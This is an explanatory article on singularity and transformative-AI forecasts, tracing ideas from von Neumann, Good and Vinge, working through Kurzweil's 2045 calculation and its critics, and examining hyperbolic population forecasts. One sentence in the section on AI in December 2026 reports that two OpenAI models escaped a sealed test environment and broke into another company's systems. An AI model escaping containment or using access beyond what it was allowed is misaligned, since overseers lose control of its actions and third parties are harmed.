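# Singularity forecasts for 2045 and 2050, and how far society can be predicted after transformative AI

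## What is meant by the singularity and by transformative AI

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change transforms human life beyond what people could describe from earlier experience. In most versions the cause is superhuman AI, artificial intelligence far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. People have predicted dates for the singularity since the 1960s, and several well-known predictions fall around 2045 to 2050, including the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2045. Other forecasters instead ask about transformative AI, which is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The two terms overlap and are often used interchangeably, but a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other.

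### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" entered discussions of human history through a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam mentioned no date and no thinking machines, and the sentence is his summary of the conversation, so it is hard to know how much weight von Neumann put on the idea. Ulam called most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, "amazingly correct", but the calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

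Von Neumann did think about machines that build machines in other work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, quotes his 1949 lectures on automata, or self-operating machines. He argued that an automaton below a critical level of complexity can produce only automata simpler than itself. Above that level, each one can produce something more complex, and the process can become "explosive".

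In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the term now covers any feedback process in which AI improves AI, so that each advance speeds the next. Good also thought that if someone could build a machine with ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

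Good's predictions show that a forecaster can get the technology roughly right and still miss the date by decades. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. Neither rested on a calculation, and Good presented his conclusions as mainly his own opinions. He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement and highly capable with language. That is a fair description of the leading AI models of 2026, although he also thought that miniature radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

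Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the singularity its present meaning. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*'s entry "Singularity" cites a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* in which Vinge compares the coming change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, made greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the event. Vinge read von Neumann as having meant ordinary technical progress. He saw four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

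Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, by 2023, and then made the claim more specific: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." It did not occur before 2005, and as of December 2026 the later limit is still four years away, so the forecast is unresolved. Vinge also described how it could fail. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers assumed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further progress needed. In notes for a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) still called the singularity "not at all a sure thing".

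### Three claims that share one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up. People, however, tend to expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong form of the view is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

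Vinge's school is called the event horizon. The Long Now Foundation describes a black hole's event horizon as the region around it where light and everything else disappears from our universe. In history, the event horizon is the supposed date beyond which people today can say little or nothing about the future. The school's core claim is only that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival would be absolutely unpredictable.

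The third school, to which Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself, is the intelligence explosion. Its strong claim requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggered only half of another, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … would never exceed 2, and the process would fade out. If each triggered more than one, the process would continue at the speed of electronics until it reached physical limits.

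The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict, and Yudkowsky used Moore's law to show why. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose someone extends this trend to 2099, past the arrival of AI more intelligent than people. On the strong event-horizon view, no forecast for 2099 is possible. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, a forecast is possible but this one is far too low, because the trend reflects the pace of human engineers, who would no longer be doing the engineering. These two views also conflict with each other, because the intelligence-explosion view predicts a rapid climb to the physical limits after superhuman AI arrives, and the strong event-horizon view rules out any prediction about that period.

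A forecaster can avoid part of the conflict by using the smooth curve only to estimate when superhuman AI will arrive. Used this way, the curve doesn't support claims about the decades that follow, but many popular accounts use the same curve to predict both.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Two growth patterns underlie many of the dates. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so the quantity can become enormous but is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, so the formula reaches infinity at a definite date, called its finite-time singularity. In the invented example below, both quantities start at 1 and first double after 20 years. The exponential one keeps doubling every 20 years, while each doubling of the hyperbolic one takes half as long as the one before.

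| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 35 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 39 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 40 | 4 | infinite |
| 60 | 8 | no meaningful value |

Someone with measurements from only years 0 and 20 could not tell the exponential curve from the hyperbolic one, although only the hyperbolic formula breaks down, in year 40. An exponential curve has no special year, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the curve crosses it. A hyperbolic curve already includes a date, the year in which its formula reaches infinity. That date need not correspond to any event, because nothing real becomes infinite and actual growth must leave the curve before then.

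Vinge's singularity does not depend on either curve. In the 2005 notes, he described a singularity in the mathematical sense as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

### Transformative AI

The other term began with a funder's need to describe very large effects without settling arguments about minds. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (today Coefficient Giving) would use "transformative AI": for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI system passes by meeting any one of these descriptions:

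- It can do everything that human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

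The scale of change meant by "transformative AI" is easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much smaller change. His charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history show a far larger change after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

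Usage of "transformative AI" still varies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three levels, all involving practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative AI" would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative AI" would change most areas of life, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative AI" would match the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and this level corresponds to Karnofsky's use of "transformative AI". A forecast of transformative AI in the second sense is much weaker than one in Karnofsky's sense, and may well come true much sooner.

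Unlike a singularity, transformative AI is defined only by the size of its effect, so AI could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky's examples include systems that speed up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments. The definition does not require AI to improve itself or imply that the result is beyond prediction, though it does imply some difficulty for forecasters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who described the industrial revolution as a phase transition in which "the old parameters no longer hold". Statisticians call this a structural break, a change in how a system works that makes relationships measured in the past unreliable. A structural break invalidates some forecasts but not others, so it is a weaker obstacle to prediction than an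 event horizon.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years (by 2036) at 10% or more. Muehlhauser added that its full impact need not have occurred by then, but might be more or less settled. Society can therefore change years after the technology arrives.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Models do less well at ordinary professional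 work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. AI thus outdoes the best people on some of the hardest intellectual problems, but it is not yet superhuman in the sense of outdoing them on nearly all intellectual tasks.

Several people who run AI companies nevertheless say that the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", words that Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, quote in order to dispute them. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Jack Clark (2026),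 in *Import AI 477*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, called it "evident" that the early stages of the singularity are under way, and gave as background the AI systems that now work at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own. Others disagree. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

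Much of this dispute is about what "singularity" means. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, starting an intelligence explosion. The meaning of "event horizon" has shifted in the same way. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity had passed it, he meant the point at which AI begins to improve itself, according to *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025), whereas Vinge meant a limit on what people can foresee. AI already helps to build better AI, but it can do so without reaching superhuman ability or making the future unknowable, so the announcements of 2026 do not fulfil Vinge's 1993 forecast. Vinge anticipated the argument over them in the 2005 notes, where he distinguished a hard takeoff, perhaps shorter than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff that lasts years and whose beginning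 and end might remain "a matter of debate".

### The date and what follows it

Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The first prediction was wrong, but this has no bearing on the second, which could still be right whenever such a machine arrives.

When the event will come is a separate question from what anyone can know about life after it, and people can hold a firm view on either without having one on the other. For instance, someone might think that superhuman AI would probably lead to lock-in (a state in which some feature of society, such as its values or its rulers, becomes fixed for a very long time) but have no idea in which decade superhuman AI will arrive. Kurzweil's trend lines, surveys of AI researchers and panels of superforecasters (people with a measured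 record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, mostly about events within a year or two) all bear on the date. Anyone can check a forecast of the date once that date has passed. Good's forecast had a horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, of about 35 years, and by the end of 2000 it was clearly wrong.

Statements about life after transformative AI are conditional forecasts, meaning that they predict what will happen if a stated event occurs. Nobody can check them until it does. Until then, the evidence for or against them comes mainly from how well people foresaw the results of earlier upheavals and from arguments about what even a superhuman intelligence could not change. A projection of the world's population in 2050 depends both on when superhuman AI arrives and on what people can foresee after that. If it arrives in 2060, the projection faces only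 the usual errors. If it arrives in 2035, the projection is useful only if people can still foresee birth and death rates.

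## How Kurzweil calculated the year 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 by extending the long fall in the price of computing. He estimated how many calculations all human brains perform together and projected how many calculations a year's spending on new computers would buy. He then chose the year in which those computers would perform a billion times as many calculations as the brains. The date depends mostly on how fast computing gets cheaper after about 2030, which is also the weakest part of the forecast.

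### The arithmetic

Kurzweil measured computing power in calculations per second (cps). He estimated the brain's computing power from computer models that reproduce the work of individual brain regions. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained that four such estimates for the whole brain ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ cps (10¹⁶ is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros), and that he used the highest to be cautious. With the world's population rounded up to ten billion, all human brains together come to 10²⁶ cps.

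*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the remaining steps. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s. The world was spending more than $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars buys a billion times as much computing as $1,000, which gives the following totals.

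| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bought by $1,000 | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Yearly spending | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computing added in a year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
| Compared with all human brains (10²⁶ cps) | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expected the machines built in a single year to exceed the intelligence of all humanity a billionfold. He expected a year's machines to match humanity by the early 2030s, with advantages such as accuracy and the ability to run constantly at full capacity, but he thought this would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity.

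Spending is the same in both columns, so the whole difference between them comes from the price of computing.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects the price to keep falling because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel, he defines it as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Moore's law is one case. Kurzweil traces the same trend back to electromechanical machines of the 1880s, long before transistors, and expects some new technology to continue it when transistors reach their physical limits. The law is a pattern in past prices and an explanation for it, so it supports a future date only if the pattern continues.

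In the 2001 essay that set out the law, Kurzweil made a stronger claim, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011): "There's even exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth." He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The resulting curve, often called double exponential, has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth, but it stays finite at every date. Kurzweil therefore calls "singularity" a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite.

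The 2045 date depends on the stronger version, which is easy to confuse with the ordinary one because both produce impressive charts.

### What happens to the date if doubling does not speed up

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 takes about 30 doublings. Only some 14 years separate the early 2030s from the mid-2040s, so each doubling would have to take five or six months. Kurzweil also gave an estimate for the early 2030s that was a thousand times higher. From there, reaching 10²⁶ would take 20 doublings of about eight months each.

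Computing has never become cheaper at anything like that pace for long. Kurzweil reports in the sequel that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had roughly 18 years earlier, in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings, or one about every 16 months.

More recent measurements show even slower growth. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar grew about 49% a year, which means a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives the same rate. Three years is a short period, and growth was uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rapid rise as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. But the rate is similar over a longer period.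 Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which also means a doubling about every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's figures are averages over all chips sold and use the peak speeds on specification sheets, whereas Kurzweil's chart follows the best machine available at each date, so the two series need not match exactly, but neither shows a doubling time close to six months.

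The table below starts from 10¹⁷ cps per $1,000 in 2031 and shows when the price would reach Kurzweil's level for the singularity.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months | Needed for Kurzweil's date | 14 | 2045 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to about 2023 | 40 | 2071 |
| 1.4 years | Epoch AI, fast end of range | 42 | 2073 |
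| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, central estimate | 51 | 2082 |
| 2.3 years | Epoch AI, slow end of range | 69 | 2100 |

Even these dates may be too early, because the price in 2031 is a forecast. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 works out to about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ cps for $1,000, if one operation on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format common in AI) counts as one of Kurzweil's calculations. If that amount doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ cps around 2041, a decade later than forecast.

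A slower pace also makes the date more sensitive to every other assumption. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, computing power has to double ten more times. That delays the singularity by only about five years at his pace, but by 17 years at one doubling every 1.7 years.

Higher spending could make up some of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, because buyers are spending more and getting more for each dollar. Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. It was roughly $200 billion in 2025, and at the growth rate these figures imply, it would exceed the world economy's present annual output in about twelve years.

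### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's other famous date, 2029, came from the same trends but is much less exposed to this problem. In the 2005 book he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, and he also made a public bet on 2029. In this test, a judge holds written conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. In the dialogue *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), he predicted that machine intelligence would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century" and then soar past it.

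The forecast depends on hardware that can perform 10¹⁶ cps, enough for a single brain, and on suitable software. Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. In the 2006 reply, he allowed about twenty years to do this for the several hundred regions. He added that intelligent algorithms could also come from other sources, and that he used the brain mainly to show that suitable software was possible.

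At the average price Epoch AI found for late 2025, hardware that performs 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second cost a little under $60,000, which any company and many individuals could easily afford. The 2029 forecast can therefore already be tested without a further fall in price, and it could come true even if $1,000 never buys 10²⁶ cps.

The weaker version of Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 requires AI only to pass for human in conversation, which is a narrow test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a far stronger version, in which AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do". With three years left, the stronger version is still undecided, since AI falls short of professional standards in much ordinary work. *Machines of Loving Grace* also reports that Kurzweil rated his past predictions 86 percent accurate, although some independent estimates are much lower.

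### What the 2024 sequel kept and changed

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps both the 2029 and 2045 dates. Kurzweil writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", and cites the 11,200-fold gain in computing per dollar and the success of AI at games, driving, essay writing and professional exams. The AI results support the 2029 forecast, but the gain in computing per dollar is weak evidence for 2045, since a steady doubling every 16 months would put the Singularity in the 2070s.

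The increase in intelligence that Kurzweil predicts has shrunk. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the machines. The figure on the cover of the sequel is "a millionfold", and in the introduction Kurzweil describes people adding millions of times the computational power that biology gave them. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so lowering the target should have brought the date forward if the two numbers measured the same thing. They may not, because the 2005 calculation compares all the computing added in a year with all human brains, while the newer figure is about what each person gains.

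In the 2024 introduction, Kurzweil shifts the emphasis and describes the singularity as a merger in which nanotechnology connects human brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. He had long expected such a merger, but his calculation of 2045 did not include it. Under this definition, the date also depends on when surgeons or nanorobots will be able to link a brain to a data centre, which cannot be predicted from a trend in the price of computing.

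### Why a billion?

AI Impacts found no clear reason why the singularity should occur at a billion times human capacity. The number might be an upper limit, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened. But if machines with the capacity of all humanity are built every year from the early 2030s, that would already seem to be a profound disruption.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, had made a similar point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he argued mathematically that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. Plotted on an ordinary scale, it always seems to shoot upwards at about the present. If the chart is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes flat and a new vertical part appears at the end. An observer at any time in the past would have seen a singularity approaching, so Kelly calls the singularity a "phantom" whose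 apparent date depends on when the chart is drawn.

Kurzweil agreed that the curve is smooth and has no special point, but replied that the same rate of growth can have very different effects at different times. He gave the early internet as an example. When the network grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it grew from 10 million to 80 million about ten years later, the curve had the same shape, but the growth transformed the world.

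This is a good answer to the claim that smooth growth cannot have dramatic effects, but it doesn't justify the date. Setting the level at which computing becomes transformative requires knowledge of society, and Kurzweil offers no evidence that the level is a billion times humanity's computing power. Under his own price assumptions, the choice of level has little effect on the date, since machines equal humanity in about 2031, exceed it a millionfold in about 2040 and a billionfold in 2045. If the price of computing halves only every 1.7 years, the dates become about 2031, 2065 and 2082.

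AI Impacts also pointed out that Kurzweil compares the computing capacity built in one year with the total capacity of human brains. He should have counted all the machines in use, but the error has little effect on the date. With production doubling every 16 months, the total would be about two and a half times one year's output even if no machine ever wore out, and counting it would bring the date forward by less than two years. At the much faster pace Kurzweil assumed, the difference is a couple of months.

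### Whether software keeps pace

Kurzweil calculated the 2045 date from hardware alone. Elsewhere in the book, he acknowledged that hardware is not enough, but argued that the software would be ready in time because knowledge of the brain was also growing exponentially. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil never compared this progress with progress in hardware or converted it into years, so his argument does not show that the software would be ready by a particular date.

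Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought the software would not be ready by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary of his 2011 article, Allen saw three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves instead expected a "complexity brake", in which researchers find more variation the more closely they look at the brain, so each step forward gets harder. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book and had answered only the 2001 essay.

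Companies built today's models more or less from scratch, by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data, so the pace of progress depended on neither brain scans nor the complexity brake. Neuroscientists are still far from a working account of every brain region. Kurzweil was closer than Allen on how soon capable software would appear, though he mainly expected it to come from studying the brain.

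Software progress may be the best defence of 2045. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks how much it costs to reach a given score on AI benchmarks. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate that hardware improves by a factor of 1.49 each year, this means a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective computing every year. At that rate, the amount doubles every five and a half months, which is almost exactly the pace Kurzweil's date requires.

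The match is only limited evidence for the date. The threefold gain is in the computation needed for tasks models can already do, and it is unclear how much of it carries over to new tasks. Efficiency gains also have a limit, since every program needs some computation, and an estimate from a few years of language models is weak evidence about whether such gains can last until 2045. Still, software and hardware progress together give a better reason to think the date plausible than Kurzweil's original calculation does.

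### Whether the curve flattens

Exponential growth in the real world eventually slows. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, built a case against the singularity on this fact. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic curve, or S-curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

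Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. A population of rabbits in a fenced field grows this way. Growth is nearly exponential while there is plenty of grass, then slows as the field fills up. When the curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, it differs from the matching exponential by about 15%, which Modis thinks most people would notice. From that point the quantity can grow only about sevenfold.

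Modis next asked how much growth remains when a process begins to seriously affect society. He looked at US oil production, transistors per chip and world population, and placed this point at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. If computing was at that stage when Kurzweil wrote, it could grow at most about 14-fold, a tiny fraction of the growth the singularity would need.

These cases are weak evidence about computing. There are only three, and for transistors Modis required the fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s rather than finding that ceiling in the data. According to Modis, Kurzweil accepted that the growth of computing must end but placed the end long after the singularity, and argued that when one technology reaches the top of its S-curve, another begins a new one. Modis answered that such a series of curves follows a larger S-curve of its own. He may be right, but that doesn't establish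 where the larger curve levels off. Defenders of Kurzweil often cite the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform about 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The 10²⁶ cps in Kurzweil's forecast is far below that limit, although the cost of factories or electricity could stop the trend much sooner.

Modis also made forecasts that people can now check. He expected the share of internet users outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, followed by a lull. According to Kurzweil, social media and smartphones connected a majority of the world's population by 2024, which would be impossible under that ceiling. Modis also expected transistors per chip to increase at most eightfold further. Performance per dollar has risen far more since 2016 alone, but better design can raise it even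 when transistor counts stop growing.

Another of Modis's criticisms is harder to answer, because he had compiled some of Kurzweil's evidence himself. A chart near the start of the 2005 book shows major events, from the Big Bang to the internet, occurring closer and closer together. Modis had collected the data from 15 timelines, and he now listed their faults. Only twelve were independent, he had supplied the dates for one, and another consisted of his own guesses. An exponential curve fitted to these events put the next great milestone in 2009 and the one after it in 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022. An S-curve fitted slightly better and put the next milestone in 2033. Modis also noted that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which alone could make history seem to accelerate.

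### From cheap computing to economic growth

The economist John Quiggin doubts that computing would transform the economy merely by becoming as cheap as Kurzweil predicted. He first made this argument in a review of Kurzweil's book, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), and returned to it in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). A doubling every two years makes computing a thousand times more powerful in twenty years. People might use this power to do much the same things as before, faster and at almost no cost. Computing would then contribute less and less to growth, like any good that becomes practically free, and the rest of the economy would continue as usual. Alternatively, digital technology could take over one activity after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress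 jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. A few years of such growth across the whole economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if it fell short of a singularity.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If elasticity is above one, people spend more on computing in total as it gets cheaper, and its share of the economy grows; if it is below one, the share shrinks. The economy continues along its familiar path only if elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge. In 2005 he judged that elasticity was slightly above one. He was unconvinced by the singularity but would not rule out extremely rapid growth.

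Economic growth has shown little sign of accelerating so far. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that Kurzweil's 2001 essay implied the US economy would soon grow by at least 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021, and the post attributes both years to ordinary economic ups and downs. Kurzweil argues in the sequel that official statistics miss most of the benefit of digital products because so many are free. By his estimate, American social media users received more than $1 trillion in value in a year when they brought in about $36 billion in advertising revenue. If he is right, the statistics could also miss much of the value of later AI, so a large rise in measured output would be a poor test of whether the singularity had arrived.

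Spending on AI chips is growing for now even as the price of performance falls, as it would if the price elasticity of demand were above one. But part of that spending is a bet on revenue that AI companies have yet to earn. In late November, Quiggin (2026) described two possibilities in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. In one, superintelligent agents take over the economy. In the other, AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, while most others change little and investors lose most of the money they put into data centres. He found the second "a bit more plausible", but added that no one can tell for sure.

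## Dates obtained from accelerating population and economic growth

World population and economic output grew roughly hyperbolically over most of recorded history. A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a finite date, so other forecasters fitted curves to both and used that date, without having to choose how much growth would count as a singularity, as Kurzweil did with computing. Most of the dates found this way fall between 1987 and 2078, including 2047 and 2052. The most famous, 13 November 2026, passed last month, when the world population was a little over eight billion.

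### The hyperbolic law

Let N be the population and t the time. In exponential growth dN/dt = aN, and the growth rate a is constant. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises with the size of the population, as aN^k, where k is some positive number:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1+k) and integrating from a starting population N₀ gives

N₀^(−k) − N^(−k) = akt

and solving for N gives

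N(t) = (N₀^(−k) − akt)^(−1/k)

The expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(akN₀^k). Because its exponent is negative, N becomes infinite then. The growth rate at the start is aN₀^k, so the time left is 1/(k × the starting growth rate). A population growing by 2% a year has 50 years left if k is 1, and 500 years if k is 0.1. However small k is, N becomes infinite at a finite date unless k is exactly zero, in which case growth is exponential. When k is 1, the formula becomes N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, and each doubling takes half of the remaining time.

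The usual explanation for a positive k is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming, medicine and machinery let the world support more people. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a plough or a field, so one discovery can raise output everywhere.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives a worked example of accelerating growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice as many workers, factories and skills produce twice as much, and twice as much technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The economy can now reinvest four times as much, adding 4 units to each input instead of 1. Each input grows from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second, and would grow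 49-fold in the third. Growth would not have accelerated like this if technology had stayed the same or had improved at a fixed rate regardless of output.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, were the first to fit this law to world population. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people are different because they communicate, so they can join forces against nature instead of only competing with one another. A larger population might therefore grow faster.

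They collected 24 independent estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best-fitting curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

The exponent is almost 1, so the curve is nearly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the margin of error on the final date was 5.5 years. The fraction 0.87 puts the date in mid-November. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

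The table compares the formula with the actual population. The last column shows how fast the population would have to grow in that year to stay on the curve.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | just over 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14.4% |

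The world's population was ahead of the forecast in 1975 and still ahead in 1987, when it reached five billion. It fell behind only in the 1990s. But the formula required the growth rate to keep rising, and that rate peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and had halved by 2020. Anyone who checked only the total population would have missed the formula's failure for more than twenty years.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer. Until then, extra output had mostly fed a larger population. Once families used it to live better instead, more ideas no longer led to more people. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the average family to just over two children. Otherwise, they warned, technology would keep people fed but their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Birth rates fell close to the proposed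 level without any worldwide control.

The formula also fails when extended far into the past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

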